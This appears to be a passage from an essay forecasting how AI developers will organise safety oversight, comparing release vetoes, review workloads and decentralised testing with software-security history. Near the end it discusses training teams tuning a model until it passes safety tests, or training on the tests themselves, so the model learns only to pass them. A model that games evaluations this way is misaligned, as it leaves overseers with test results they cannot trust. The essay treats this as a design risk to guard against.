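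The forecast depends on training teams sharing the same computing systems. The forecast would be wrong if each team built its own monitors and the central group could not see their alerts. It would also be wrong if a developer cut its central evaluation staff while training more models, and independent testers found no more failures than before. The second result would suggest researchers had found something closer to Google's compiler rule.

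### Release authority when harm comes first

The software cases give little reason to expect AI safety teams to hold a strong veto over releases. Microsoft let executives hear appeals, firms in the surveys usually have a risk owner sign off, and AWS is the only case of a firmer veto. OpenAI's framework also leaves the decision to its chief executive. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could be different because boards and committees have had formal roles there, but directors are not safety staff. A documented case of safety staff stopping a launch against the chief executive's wishes would count against this prediction. A law requiring outside approval would make the prediction largely irrelevant, because the company would no longer have the final decision.

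A second objection to the software comparison is that a veto over releases could come too late, because models have already done harm during testing. The important decision would then come earlier, during training and internal use. Software firms offer less guidance there, because unfinished software rarely does harm.

AI agents increase the number of experiments that need a safety decision. If a developer uses them to run 1,000 experiments in a week, reviewing each one for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about 13 full-time people. Reviewing five large training runs for 40 hours each would take five people. A central group can have people review the large runs, but it will need software to apply conditions to the experiments.

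Black Duck describes a similar arrangement for software. A risk owner approves the release conditions once, and automation applies them, as long as someone keeps checking that the conditions are accurate and the automation works. OpenAI's rule that each agent job must link to an approved safety case works in much the same way.

Other developers may not adopt a veto like the one OpenAI has proposed for large runs, because of commercial pressure. The forecast would be wrong if, at the end of 2028, two of the three developers still let a training team continue its largest runs without recorded approval from outside the team.

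### What will move out

By 2005, Microsoft's product teams were doing most of the hands-on security work. Black Duck describes how tools can also move to developers. Specialists first run a scanner centrally, then mentor developers as they learn to configure it and interpret its results. The case for moving safety training techniques into model training teams is even stronger, because whoever trains the model has to apply them. A central team can invent a technique but can't easily add it to a model another team has finished training.

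Timing is the main reason for doubt. When Microsoft broke up its central department in 2014, Charney pointed to the many specialists and practices in place throughout the company after a decade of central effort. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team only in 2023. If routine safety work moves to the teams that train models before they have enough staff who know how to do it, less of it could get done.

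A training team that adjusts a model until it passes a safety test may teach it only to pass that test. Software scans mostly avoid this problem, because when a developer changes code until the warning clears, the flaw is usually gone. Training teams should therefore run the familiar tests themselves, while a central group reruns a sample of them and keeps other tests that the training teams have never seen.

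The prediction will be wrong if central safety staff at two of the three developers still run most standard tests on every new model at the end of 2028. A developer might also move the tests to other teams, discover that one of them had trained its model on the tests, and return the work to central staff. That would be a clearer case of a technical function returning to a central group than any in the software record.
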